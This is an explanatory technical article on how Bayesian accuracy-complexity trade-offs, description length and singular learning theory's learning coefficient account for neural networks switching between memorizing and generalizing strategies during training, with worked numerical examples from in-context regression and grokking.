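# Bayesian accuracy-complexity trade-offs as explanations of strategy switching in neural networks

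## Networks that change strategy during training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. At each step of training, an algorithm runs the network on some examples, computes the *loss* (a number that measures how far the predictions are from the right answers) and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. The loss often falls smoothly, but how the network arrives at its predictions can change much more than the loss curve suggests. In several experiments, a network learned to solve its task one way and later switched to another.

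Bayesian accuracy-complexity trade-offs are one family of explanations for these changes. A *strategy* is a way of mapping inputs to predictions that a network can implement, defined by behaviour regardless of internal wiring. A *transient solution* is a strategy that a network adopts during training and later abandons. Proponents hold that the network behaves as if it were choosing among strategies by weighing how well each fits the data against how complex it is. As data accumulate, fit counts for more, and the preferred strategy can change. The claim is about the outcome of training and does not require any part of the network to make the comparison.

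### In-context learning and mixtures of tasks

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer takes a sequence of items and makes a prediction at each position, using the item there and any of the items before it. Its characteristic operation, attention, computes for each position a weighted mixture of information from earlier positions.

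This allows *in-context learning*, in which the network picks up a task from examples in its input without any change to its parameters. *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) gives the example of a prompt that pairs "up" with "down" and "low" with "high" and ends with "small", which a language model continues with "big". In-context learning is usually contrasted with *in-weights learning*, where the answer comes from information stored in the parameters during training.

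To study this in a controlled setting, researchers train on a mixture of T tasks, which they draw from a broad distribution and then fix. Each training sequence contains fresh examples of one of these tasks, picked at random, and only the examples indicate which one. The number T is the *task diversity*.

The running example is the version of in-context linear regression introduced in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023). A task is a vector w of eight numbers, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. A sequence consists of sixteen pairs (x, y), where x is a random vector of eight numbers and y = w·x plus Gaussian noise of variance σ² = 0.25. The transformer predicts each y from its x and the preceding pairs, and the loss is the squared error averaged over the sixteen positions.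 Every sequence is new, so memorizing sequences does not help the network, but it can memorize the T task vectors used in training.

### The generalizing and the memorizing predictor

The two relevant strategies are each optimal for a slightly different problem. Describing them requires three terms from Bayesian inference, the standard method for updating probabilities using data.

The *prior* is the probability of each candidate before any data arrive. In the regression problem, the candidates are the possible vectors w, and the prior gives higher probability to the more common ones.

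The *likelihood* of a candidate is the probability it assigns to the observed data. A vector w that nearly reproduces the observed y values has a high likelihood. Under Gaussian noise, the likelihood falls exponentially with the sum of squared errors.

The *posterior* is the probability of each candidate given the data. It is calculated by multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. The posterior stays close to the prior when there are few data, but the likelihood dominates as the amount of data grows.

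The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the posterior mean, the average over candidates weighted by their posterior probabilities. Which predictor this yields depends on the prior. Suppose that the context holds k−1 pairs. Stack their inputs as the rows of a matrix X and their targets in a vector y. If the prior is the Gaussian from which the tasks originally came, the posterior mean of w is

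$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y ,$$

where I is the identity matrix. This is ridge regression: least squares with a penalty that shrinks the estimate towards zero, strongly when examples are few. It is the *generalizing predictor*, the optimal strategy for the whole distribution from which tasks come.

If the prior instead puts probability 1/T on each of the training tasks w₁, …, w_T and nothing elsewhere, the posterior mean is

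$$\hat{w}_{\text{dMMSE}} = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\, w_t}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t}, \qquad p_t = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}(y_j - w_t^\top x_j)^2\Big).$$

The name stands for discrete minimum mean squared error. The formula averages all the stored tasks, weighting each by how well it fits the context. This is the *memorizing predictor*, which is optimal for the finite set of tasks in training. Both strategies then predict the next target as ŵ·x.

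Suppose a one-dimensional problem has two training tasks, w = 1 and w = −1, with σ² = 0.25 as before. If the true task is w = 1 and the context holds one noisy pair, x = 1 and y = 0.9, dMMSE estimates w at more than 0.99 while ridge estimates 0.72, so memorizing the training tasks gives the better estimate. If the true task is instead a new one, w = 0.3, and the context holds ten pairs with x = 1 and y = 0.3, ridge estimates 0.29. dMMSE estimates 1.0 because w = 1 is the closer of the two training tasks, and further examples only strengthen this error.

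At every finite T, dMMSE has the lower training loss. The training sequences really do come from T equally likely tasks, so the prior behind dMMSE is exactly right for them and its prediction is the conditional mean of the target. For any other predictor f the average squared error on the training distribution then splits into two parts:

$$L(f) = L(\text{dMMSE}) + \mathbb{E}\big[(f - \text{dMMSE})^2\big].$$

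Ridge's excess loss is therefore the mean squared difference between its predictions and dMMSE's. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* that the two estimates differ most early in the sequence, when the context holds too few examples to determine w and the prior still matters.

For any fixed context, the dMMSE estimate converges to the ridge estimate as T grows. The sums in the dMMSE formula run over T random draws from the Gaussian, and by the law of large numbers, these sums divided by T approach the Gaussian integrals that give ridge. But convergence can be slow. Raventós and colleagues found that dMMSE was still far worse than ridge on new tasks at T around 2¹⁵ (32,768), so convergence doesn't explain why a network matches ridge at such a T.

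### The first observations

Raventós and colleagues trained one transformer for each of many values of T and compared its predictions with both formulas. Up to about 2⁶ tasks, the finished network matched dMMSE and failed on new tasks. With more tasks, its predictions moved closer to ridge, and its training loss stayed above the attainable minimum. They then gave the networks more sequences per task at fixed T. This moved the predictions away from ridge when T was below a value between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵, but closer to ridge when T was above it, although one would expect more data to push all the networks towards memorizing. This value is the *task diversity threshold*, the number of tasks above which a network still uses the generalizing predictor at the end of training.

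The threshold depends on the network and how it is trained. Raventós and colleagues found it between 2¹¹ and 2¹² in a smaller transformer, and weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, lowered it. It is not settled whether networks above the threshold would keep using ridge indefinitely. When Raventós and colleagues trained the small transformer four times as long, the threshold did not move. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, dispute the conclusion that such networks would stay with ridge. In a simpler task, estimating the mix of balls in an urn, they saw a slow movement towards memorizing even at high T. They think the threshold partly reflects how long the networks were trained.

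The same small transformers provided an early example of a temporary strategy. Below the threshold, they first moved closer to ridge, then away from it as they approached dMMSE. Panwar and colleagues used the same regression problem and tracked the loss on new tasks during training. For T from 2⁷ to 2¹¹, this out-of-distribution loss fell until it equalled the loss on training tasks, at which point the network agreed with ridge. The out-of-distribution loss then rose again, and the network ended training between ridge and dMMSE. Panwar and colleagues named this effect "forgetting".

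*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports that in-context learning was also transient outside regression, in transformers trained to label images of handwritten characters. Each sequence held eight image-label pairs and a query image. The pairs always included the query's class, so the network could copy the label from the context. It could also store the labels in its weights, since they never changed during training. To tell the strategies apart, the researchers tested the networks on sequences with randomly reassigned labels, which only in-context learning can handle. Accuracy on this test rose and then decayed, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same set-up had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak; Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million.

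In the same work, in-context learning decayed more gradually when there were more classes, much as more tasks favour ridge in regression. A penalty on the squared size of the parameters seemed to remove the decay altogether over the training times tested, and the researchers inferred that in-context learning was the solution with smaller weights. The strategy that replaces it is less clear-cut than the 2023 account suggested. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues later found that this final strategy is a hybrid that combines stored associations with the labels present in the context.

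*Grokking* is a delayed switch in the opposite direction, from memorizing the training examples to a rule that also works on unseen ones. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first described it in small transformers trained to fill in tables of arithmetic operations. In their best-known example, division modulo 97 with half of the table as training data, accuracy on the training half was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until about 100,000 steps and was nearly perfect only after close to a million.

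### Two questions that need one answer

Singh and colleagues asked in 2023 why a strategy with a higher training loss appears at all, and why another then replaces it. They settled neither question, and an explanation that answers one tends to make the other harder to answer.

Accuracy alone explains why dMMSE replaces ridge, but not why the network learns ridge first. Training lowers the loss, and dMMSE has a lower loss than ridge. Singh and colleagues made a similar conjecture for image labels. They suggested that copying from the context depends on an imperfect match between images, which leaves a little loss that stored labels can remove. But by this reasoning, the network should head for the memorizing strategy from the start.

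Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network only appears to generalize because it lacks the capacity to store T vectors precisely and so remembers them imprecisely. They replaced each stored task in dMMSE with a small Gaussian cloud and chose the width that worked best on new tasks, but the transformer still beat this smoothed version. Wurgaft and colleagues argue more generally that a network with too little capacity could underfit in many ways, so limited capacity does not explain why it underfits in the way that matches the true source of the tasks.

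Ridge is simpler than dMMSE because its formula is the same for every T, whereas dMMSE needs the training tasks themselves, which come to 8,192 numbers at T = 1,024. If training tends to find simple strategies first, ridge should appear first, as Panwar and colleagues suggested. But a fixed preference for simplicity does not explain why the network later switches away from ridge, because neither strategy's complexity changes during training.

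Carroll and colleagues propose that both considerations operate and that the balance between them shifts over training. The Bayesian version uses prior, likelihood and posterior again, this time treating the strategies as the candidates and the training sequences as the data. A *simplicity prior* gives less probability to strategies that take longer to describe, so ridge starts out more probable. The likelihood favours dMMSE by an amount that grows with the number of sequences, so the *posterior odds*, the ratio of the two strategies' probabilities given the data and the prior, eventually shift in favour of dMMSE.

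Raventós and colleagues called in-context learning above the threshold "non-Bayesian" because the network does not use the T training tasks as its prior over w. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that preferring ridge can be Bayes-optimal if the learner also has a prior over strategies. The two claims are compatible because the first concerns the prior over w and the second concerns the prior over strategies.

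Any such account must also explain grokking, in which a network memorizes first and learns the general rule later. "Simple strategies first" can explain both cases only if the complexity measure ranks a memorized table as simpler than a rule but ridge as simpler than dMMSE, or if something besides complexity determines what a network finds first.

In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) reject the view that two strategies compete. They analysed kernel regression, a method that fits combinations of fixed functions and develops no new internal features, on the same regression problem. As the number of training sequences grows, the method first learns the mean of the training tasks, then an approximation to ridge, and only then the higher-degree terms that pull its predictions towards the nearest training task. On this view, ridge is roughly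 what dMMSE looks like when learning stops early, so it can be transient without competing with dMMSE. As in the Bayesian accounts, learning runs from simple to complex, but Turnbull and Simon attribute memorization to how far the training tasks depart from a Gaussian rather than to how many there are. They report that removing the higher-order statistics of the training tasks, with T unchanged, substantially delayed memorization in transformers too. An account in which T alone sets the complexity penalty for memorizing would not predict this delay, unless removing those statistics also narrows the difference in loss between the two strategies.

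## Why more data favours the more complex strategy

The Bayesian accounts combine a difference in loss with a difference in complexity, so both must be in the same unit. When a strategy gives probability p to what happened, its loss on that example is −ln p, measured in *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For example, giving the right answer a probability of one half produces a loss of 0.69 nats. Squared error can also be converted to nats if each prediction stands for a Gaussian of variance σ² centred on it. The loss is then the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant that is the same for every strategy. In the regression problem, where σ² = 0.25, a difference of 0.01 in mean squared error equals 0.02 nats per prediction, or 0.32 nats over a sequence of sixteen.

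### The posterior odds of two strategies

Let S be the simpler strategy, C the more complex one and D a training set of n examples. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of C is P(D|C)·P(C)/P(D), and the same formula with S in place of C gives the posterior probability of S. Dividing one by the other removes P(D), which is hard to compute and does not depend on the strategy:

$$\frac{P(C\mid D)}{P(S\mid D)} = \frac{P(D\mid C)}{P(D\mid S)}\cdot\frac{P(C)}{P(S)} .$$

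The left side is the posterior odds. The first ratio on the right is the *Bayes factor*, which compares how probable the data are under each strategy, and the second is the prior odds.

If the examples are independent, the probability of the training set is the product of the probabilities of its examples, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. If L_S is the average loss of S per example, then ln P(D|S) = −n·L_S, and likewise for C. The logarithm of the Bayes factor is therefore n(L_S − L_C), which is n times the loss gap ΔL.

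A simplicity prior supplies the other factor. It gives each strategy a probability proportional to e^(−K), where K is the strategy's complexity cost in nats. The logarithm of the prior odds is then −(K_C − K_S), or minus the complexity gap ΔK. Adding the two logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{P(C\mid D)}{P(S\mid D)} = n\,\Delta L-\Delta K .$$

Each example adds ΔL nats on the side of the complex strategy, while the simple strategy's head start stays the same size. The two terms cancel at the crossover point,

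$$n^{*}=\frac{\Delta K}{\Delta L} .$$

Doubling the complexity gap doubles n*, and so does halving the loss gap. If S and C are the only candidates, the posterior probability of C is 1/(1 + e^(ΔK − nΔL)), which is an S-shaped curve in n.

### A worked example

Suppose that S has a loss of 0.70 nats per example and a complexity of 100 nats, while C has a loss of 0.65 and a complexity of 600. The loss gap is 0.05 and the complexity gap is 500, so the crossover comes at n = 500/0.05 = 10,000 examples. At that point, S totals 7,000 + 100 nats and C totals 6,500 + 600, which both equal 7,100.

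The switch is abrupt. Between n = 9,960 and n = 10,040, the log odds rise from −2 to +2 and the posterior probability of C rises from 12% to 88%. At n = 5,000, halfway to the crossover, the odds of C are still worse than 1 in 10¹⁰⁸.

The switch is abrupt well beyond this example. Raising the posterior probability of the more complex strategy from 10% to 90% takes an increase of about 4.4 in the log odds. This requires 4.4/ΔL examples, which is 4.4/ΔK as a fraction of n*. The switch can be gradual only if the complexity gap is a few nats, and the task vectors that dMMSE stores seem unlikely to take so few nats to encode. Random variation between examples doesn't make the switch much more gradual either. If the difference between the two losses has a standard deviation of 0.3 nats from one example to the next, the total over 10,000 examples has a standard deviation of 30 nats. That can move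 the crossover in a particular training set by about 600 examples, but the switch still takes only about a hundred.

Networks switch strategies far more slowly than the Bayesian calculation predicts. Some of the transformers that Panwar and colleagues trained finished between ridge and dMMSE. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compared a calculation of this kind with image classifiers and found that the classifiers moved continuously from one visual feature to another around the predicted crossover. A Bayesian account therefore has to explain both the order of the strategies and the slowness of the transition. Wurgaft and colleagues propose that evidence accumulates more slowly than the number of examples grows. Marty and colleagues suggest that a network can implement hybrids of the two strategies.

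### The same trade-off as a code length

Information theory leads to the same expression. Jorma Rissanen introduced the *minimum description length* principle in 1978, and Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* presents its earliest form as a message in two parts. The first part states a hypothesis H in L(H) bits, and the second uses H to state the data in L(D|H) bits. The best hypothesis is the one with the smallest sum. In curve fitting, a high-degree polynomial has many coefficients to state but leaves only small errors to list, while a straight line has only two coefficients but usually leaves larger errors.

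Code lengths correspond to probabilities because only a few messages can have short codes. A usable code gives every possible message its own string of binary digits, and no string may be the beginning of another, so that the receiver can tell where each message ends. Under this constraint, the sum of 2^(−length) over all messages cannot exceed 1 (the Kraft inequality). Every code therefore defines a probability distribution, which may sum to less than one, by giving each message the probability 2^(−length). Every probability distribution also has a code whose lengths equal minus the base-2 logarithms of the probabilities, up to rounding, so a message with probability 1/8 gets three digits.

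Applying this to both parts of the message gives n times the average loss L for the data and the complexity cost K for the hypothesis, for a total of nL + K. The total for S minus the total for C is nΔL − ΔK, which is again the log posterior odds. Picking a code for the hypotheses amounts to picking a prior over them. In the example, both descriptions are 7,100 nats (about 10,240 bits) long at n = 10,000.

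Marty and colleagues plot the expected total against the amount of data. Each strategy is then a straight line, with its complexity cost as the intercept and its loss as the slope, and the preferred strategy at any n is the lowest line. This covers any number of strategies, and it also shows that the preference can move in only one direction. Suppose A has the shortest total description at n₁ and B at a larger n₂. Then

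$$n_1L_A+K_A\le n_1L_B+K_B \quad\text{and}\quad n_2L_B+K_B\le n_2L_A+K_A .$$

Adding the inequalities gives (n₂ − n₁)(L_B − L_A) ≤ 0, so B's loss is no higher than A's. The first inequality then implies that B's complexity penalty is no lower than A's. Under these rules, once a more accurate strategy has replaced a simpler one, the simpler one does not return as the amount of data grows.

In an example from Grünwald, the data follow y = eˣ plus noise and the hypotheses are polynomials. The degree that the principle selects rises without limit as n grows, because no polynomial is exactly right. He uses the example to answer the complaint that simple models are no good in a complex world. He argues that preferring simple models in small samples is a sensible policy even when the source is infinitely complex, because a small sample contains too little information to choose among complicated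 models.

The weak point in this explanation is L(H). The code with lengths −log P(D|H) is in effect the only reasonable one for the data, but nothing comparable fixes the code for hypotheses, and the same hypothesis can be short under one code and long under another. Grünwald reports that, for a wide range of models, any fixed code eventually leads to the true hypothesis, but the amount of data needed depends on the code. The theory therefore gives no crossover point between strategies in neural networks without a measure of complexity. A different measure moves the crossover, and one that ranks C as the simpler strategy removes it.

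### The Occam factor and the cost of parameters

So far each strategy has made fixed predictions and complexity has entered only through the prior odds. A strategy with adjustable parameters pays a further cost, even if the prior odds are equal. MacKay, in *Bayesian Interpolation*, derives this cost from the *evidence*, the probability of the data under a model when one averages over all its parameter values instead of picking the best. Take one parameter w. Before the data arrive its prior is spread evenly over a range of width Δ⁰w, and afterwards only a narrow range Δw around the best value remains plausible. Then

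$$\text{evidence}\;\approx\;\text{best-fit likelihood}\times\frac{\Delta w}{\Delta^{0}w} .$$

The last ratio is the *Occam factor*. If w could have been anywhere in a range of 100 and the data narrow it to a range of 1, the factor is 1/100, which lowers the log evidence by ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats. Ten such independent parameters lower it by 46 nats. A flexible model is penalised because its probabilities for all possible data sets must sum to one, so it can assign only a little probability to each of the many data sets it could fit.

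*It's all in your head* (Fowlie, 2026), a review of Bayesian simplicity arguments written for physicists, compares two laws for a falling body, one quadratic in time and one with an added cubic term. Four measurements of the body's position favour the quadratic law by a factor of about 120, the product of roughly 1.2, 2.9, 18 and 2 from the successive measurements. The third measurement contributes most because the first two have largely determined the quadratic law's two parameters, while the cubic law's three parameters are still poorly constrained and its prediction is vague.

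The result depends heavily on the prior for the cubic coefficient, which Fowlie gives a width of 50 m/s³. If the width were far below 1 m/s³, the extra term could hardly alter the predictions, and the Bayes factor would be close to 1. The Occam factor therefore depends on the width of the prior as well as the number of parameters. Fowlie distinguishes this automatic penalty from the older practice of assigning lower prior probabilities to complicated laws by hand. The derivation above used a penalty assigned by hand, but a complexity gap can contain both kinds.

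The Occam factor also changes with the amount of data. The uncertainty that remains in a parameter after n examples shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so each parameter costs about ½ ln n. For a model with k parameters,

$$-\ln P(D\mid H)\;\approx\; n\hat L+\frac{k}{2}\ln n ,$$

where L̂ is the average loss at the best-fitting parameters and the approximation leaves out terms that stay bounded as n grows. Twice this expression is the *Bayesian information criterion*, or BIC. Grünwald reaches the same penalty through the two-part code. The sender has to state each parameter only to a precision of about 1/√n. A finer statement would lengthen the first part of the message by more than it shortens the second.

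A penalty that grows logarithmically with n delays the crossover but does not prevent it. Suppose the loss gap is again 0.05 and C has 100 more parameters than S, with no other complexity penalty. The crossover occurs when 0.05n = 50 ln n, which gives n ≈ 9,100 and a penalty of 456 nats. At n = 20,000, the penalty is only 495 nats, while C's advantage in fit is 1,000 nats.

Grünwald warns that the BIC approximation is in general valid only if k is much smaller than n, which excludes networks with more weights than training examples. BIC also has a problem specific to strategy switching. The same transformer can implement ridge or dMMSE, so k is the same for both and their BIC complexity penalties are equal. Singular learning theory replaces k/2 with a learning coefficient, which can differ between two solutions in one network.

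### Which strategy wins early and late

The signs of the two gaps decide the outcome. With fixed complexity costs there are four cases:

| Training loss | Complexity | Preferred at small n | Preferred at large n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | The more accurate strategy is more complex | The simpler strategy | The more accurate strategy |
| Different | The more accurate strategy is simpler | The more accurate strategy | The more accurate strategy |
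| Equal | Different | The simpler strategy | The simpler strategy |
| Equal | Equal | Neither | Neither |

Only the first case contains a transient solution, and the Bayesian accounts place in-context regression there.

If the more accurate strategy is also the simpler one, the posterior odds favour it from the start, and more strongly with every example. If a network still learns the other strategy first, either it is not following the posterior odds or the complexity that affects its learning differs from the kind used in the calculation.

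When the two strategies have equal losses, more data does not favour the more complex one. The odds stay at e^(ΔK) in favour of the simpler strategy or, with a BIC-type penalty, slowly shift further towards it. Fowlie cites a 1980 remark by the statisticians Smith and Spiegelhalter that the Bayes factor cuts back to the simpler model "whenever there is nothing to be lost by so doing".

Grokking looks like this third case. A memorized table and a general rule can both fit the training examples almost perfectly, so a Bayesian learner should prefer the simpler one throughout. Fixed complexity penalties cannot produce a delayed switch between them, but a penalty that grows with the number of table entries might.

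### What the calculation assumes

The derivation assumes a fixed list of strategies, but MacKay stresses that in practice people invent new models when the old ones fail. His extreme example, which he credits to the physicist E. T. Jaynes, is the "Sure Thing" hypothesis that the data would be exactly what they turned out to be. It fits perfectly, but it does no harm as long as its prior probability is tiny, as it should be, since there is one such hypothesis for every possible data set. Someone who thought of it after seeing the data and gave it an ordinary prior would choose it every time.

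An analysis of a network is more likely to leave out a strategy of intermediate complexity. If the worked example included a third strategy with a loss of 0.66 and a complexity cost of 200, that strategy would overtake S at n = 2,500, and C would overtake it only at n = 40,000, so no switch would occur at n = 10,000. Wurgaft and colleagues consider only two strategies. They argue that others, such as always predicting the average, very quickly become poor descriptions of the network.

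The switch would be gradual if the network could use a continuum of hybrids between S and C. Suppose that it can remove any fraction f of the loss gap of 0.05 by adding 500f² nats of complexity, so that f = 0 is S and f = 1 is C. The sum of complexity and total loss over n examples is then smallest at f = n/20,000. The shift begins with the first examples, is half complete at 10,000 and ends at 20,000, although S and C themselves are unchanged. This is the simplest way to reconcile the calculation with slow transitions, but the quadratic form is only an illustration, and the argument needs evidence about how complex partial versions of a strategy are.

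The complexity penalty must also grow more slowly than the evidence. If C needs c extra nats for every new example, as a lookup table with one entry per example would, the log odds become n(ΔL − c) − ΔK, and there is no crossover if c ≥ ΔL. The opposite failure can arise if one may redesign the code for hypotheses for each n. Grünwald describes this for Markov chains, models that predict the next symbol from a fixed number of preceding ones. At each n, one could reserve descriptions only for chains that look back over the entire sequence and predict every symbol with certainty. The principle would then select whichever chain reproduces the data exactly, and it would overfit however large n became.

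Independence allows the losses to add up. Suppose a training set of 10,000 examples consists of 1,000 distinct ones, each copied ten times. If all 10,000 are counted as independent, they supply 500 nats for C, and the two strategies come out level. The true figure is 50 nats, which leaves S far ahead. In the regression problem, the natural unit to count is the whole sequence, because its sixteen pairs share one task vector, while separate sequences are drawn independently. Full independence is not strictly necessary. Grünwald notes that evidence also grows linearly for stationary and ergodic sources, roughly those whose statistics do not drift and show up in any long enough sample.

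The Bayesian explanation is harder to apply to repeated training on a fixed dataset. In the grokking experiments, the training examples stay the same, so the posterior odds never change and the calculation gives one preferred strategy for the whole run. Applying it to training time requires the further assumption that training steps act like additional data. This assumption is more plausible when every step brings new sequences, as in the regression problem.

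Finally, the switch requires the loss gap to stay positive, and in the regression problem the gap shrinks towards zero as task diversity rises. With the complexity gap of the example, reducing the loss gap from 0.05 to 0.0005 moves the crossover from ten thousand examples to a million. Wurgaft and colleagues point out that the time to the switch can approach infinity, so the generalizing predictor would persist however long training continued.

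The gap can also change as the network learns, because learning improves each strategy. A running sum of the gaps at each example then replaces nΔL. If the gap at the i-th example falls in proportion to 1/i, the sum grows only as ln n. If it falls as 1/i², the sum has a finite limit, and C never takes over when that limit is below ΔK.

If the loss gap turns negative, more data favours the simple strategy, which can then return. In the worked example, C leads by 500 nats at n = 20,000. If the data then changed so that S's loss was 0.05 nats per example lower than C's, another 10,000 examples would bring the odds back to even. In the regression problem, this would happen if newly drawn tasks began to replace the T fixed ones.

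## Free energy and the learning coefficient

BIC cannot separate ridge from dMMSE when one transformer can implement both. Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* replaces the parameter count with a number that depends on how the loss rises around each solution.

### Why counting parameters misjudges a network

The smallest network with two layers predicts y = abx, where a and b are its weights. Only the product ab affects the predictions, so a = 2 and b = 3 give the same function as a = 1 and b = 6. If the correct slope is 6, the best settings form the curve ab = 6, and the loss is constant along it. The data therefore determine only one number, the product ab, although the network has two parameters.

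Larger networks have many more of these freedoms. If a unit always outputs zero, small changes to its incoming weights usually have no effect. With the common ReLU activation, which passes positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, doubling the weights into a unit and halving those out of it leaves the network's output the same. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, notes that the loss around a trained deep network curves in far fewer directions than there are parameters.

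Statisticians call a model *regular* if different parameter settings always give different distributions over the data and every small parameter change alters the distribution to first order. All other models are *singular*. Neural networks are prime examples of singular models (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023, *The Local Learning Coefficient*).

BIC fails for singular models because its derivation assumes the loss is quadratic around its minimum. The resulting approximation to the evidence contains the term ½ ln det H, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A single flat direction makes the determinant zero and its logarithm minus infinity. Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) explains the same failure in terms of the posterior, which in a singular model does not approach any normal distribution.

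### Measuring complexity by volume

Let w* be a local minimum of L, the expected loss over the data distribution. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameter settings near w* whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. If this volume is small, one needs many bits to pick out a setting that works, so the solution is complex. The number of bits depends on the tolerance ε, and the theory therefore uses the rate at which the volume shrinks as ε goes to zero:

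$$V(\varepsilon)\;\approx\; c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\Big(\ln\frac1\varepsilon\Big)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient* (LLC). The *multiplicity* m is a whole number, often 1, and c is a constant. When m = 1, halving a small tolerance multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so specifying a parameter within the tolerance takes λ more bits. Watanabe defined the learning coefficient for a whole parameter space, and Lau and colleagues adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single solution.

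Four simple cases show how it works:

- For one parameter with excess loss w², the condition w² < ε means |w| < √ε. This is an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. Each ordinary parameter contributes one half, which makes 2λ an effective number of parameters.
- For one parameter with excess loss w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001 it is 0.2 long, against 0.02 for w².
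- For a two-parameter bowl with excess loss w₁² + w₂², the settings within ε form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1.
- For the product w₁²w₂², the condition is |w₁w₂| < √ε. It holds in a cross-shaped region along both axes, whose area inside the square from −1 to 1 is 4√ε(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)). Here λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

The last case is the network y = abx when the correct slope is zero. At ε = 0.0001, its cross-shaped low-loss region has an area of 0.22, compared with 0.0003 for the bowl's disc. The crossing of the flat lines a = 0 and b = 0 adds only a logarithmic factor to the area, so the network still has one effective parameter, as it does when the slope is 6.

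Watanabe's general rule applies when the excess loss is a product of powers $w_j^{2k_j}$ and the volume element contains factors $|w_j|^{h_j}$. Then $\lambda$ is the smallest value of $(h_j + 1)/(2k_j)$, and $m$ is the number of coordinates that attain it. For $w^4$, $k = 2$ and $h = 0$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. For $w_1^2w_2^2$, both coordinates give $1/2$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. The bowl is a sum rather than a product, but in polar coordinates it becomes $r^2$ with volume element $r\,dr$, so $\lambda = (1 + 1)/2 = 1$. A theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 guarantees that suitable coordinates exist whenever the loss is analytic, meaning that it can be written as a power series around each point.

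Finding those coordinates is difficult. According to Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, exact values are known for specific singular models, such as reduced-rank regression, but there is still no broadly applicable method. For transformers, researchers estimate the LLC from how much the loss rises when they randomly perturb the trained weights. Algebraic geometers call the coefficient the real log canonical threshold, but conventions differ. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026), for example, takes the LLC to be half of such a threshold.

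*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) studies a small network for which theory gives the exact learning coefficients of two competing solutions. The network compresses six inputs into two hidden numbers and then reconstructs them. Its 18 parameters are six arrows in the plane, one per input, and six biases. In one solution, the arrows point to the corners of a hexagon. In the other, five arrows form a pentagon and the network doesn't represent the sixth input. BIC would assign both a coefficient of 18/2 = 9. The hexagon's LLC is 8.5 because rotating the whole figure doesn't change the network's output, which leaves one direction free. The pentagon's is 7 because the unused arrow and its bias can also vary, which frees three more directions. The pentagon is simpler but has a higher loss, 0.0687 against 0.0482.

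The LLC has an advantage over curvature-based measures of complexity. Lau and colleagues prove that it stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates that preserves the loss. For example, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's changes the curvature but not the LLC.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) depends on the data distribution and the architecture, so it does not measure how simple a strategy is in general. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a one-parameter model, f = w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The LLC is 1/2 for the identity function, at w = 1, but only 1/16 for the lookup table, at w = 0, because the loss around the table grows only as w¹⁶. This model therefore implements the table more easily than the identity function. Lau and colleagues call the example contrived and think the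 LLC may depend less on the architecture in real networks. Still, the short formula for ridge regression doesn't prove that ridge has the lower LLC in a transformer, so the LLC has to be measured.

### Watanabe's formula

The *free energy* of a region U of parameter space is minus the logarithm of its posterior weight before normalization:

$$F_n(U) = -\ln\int_U e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw ,$$

where L_n is the average loss on the n training examples, in nats, and φ is the prior over parameters. The posterior probability of U is proportional to e^(−F_n(U)), so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Watanabe's result is that, as n grows,

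$$F_n(U) = nL_n(w^*) + \lambda\ln n-(m-1)\ln\ln n + O_p(1),$$

where w* is the best setting in the region and O_p(1) stands for random terms that stay bounded as n grows. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) locates the original theorem in Watanabe's 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*.

The λ ln n term comes from the volume of parameter settings with near-minimal loss. A setting whose loss exceeds the minimum by ε has a likelihood about e^(−nε) times the maximum, so only settings with ε up to about 1/n keep much weight. Their volume is V(1/n) ≈ c·n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is λ ln n − ln c. In the first example, the integral of e^(−nw²) is √(π/n), whose negative logarithm is ½ ln n minus a constant. The volume plays the role of MacKay's Occam factor without assuming that the plausible region is Gaussian. For a regular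 model with k parameters, λ = k/2 and the formula reduces to BIC. At a singular solution, λ is smaller than k/2, so BIC overstates the penalty.

The theorem requires examples drawn independently from one distribution, a closed and bounded region, and a log-likelihood that is analytic in the parameters, which rules out kinks. ReLU units can produce kinks, and Chen and colleagues found that the loss of their network is not analytic at solutions shaped like a square.

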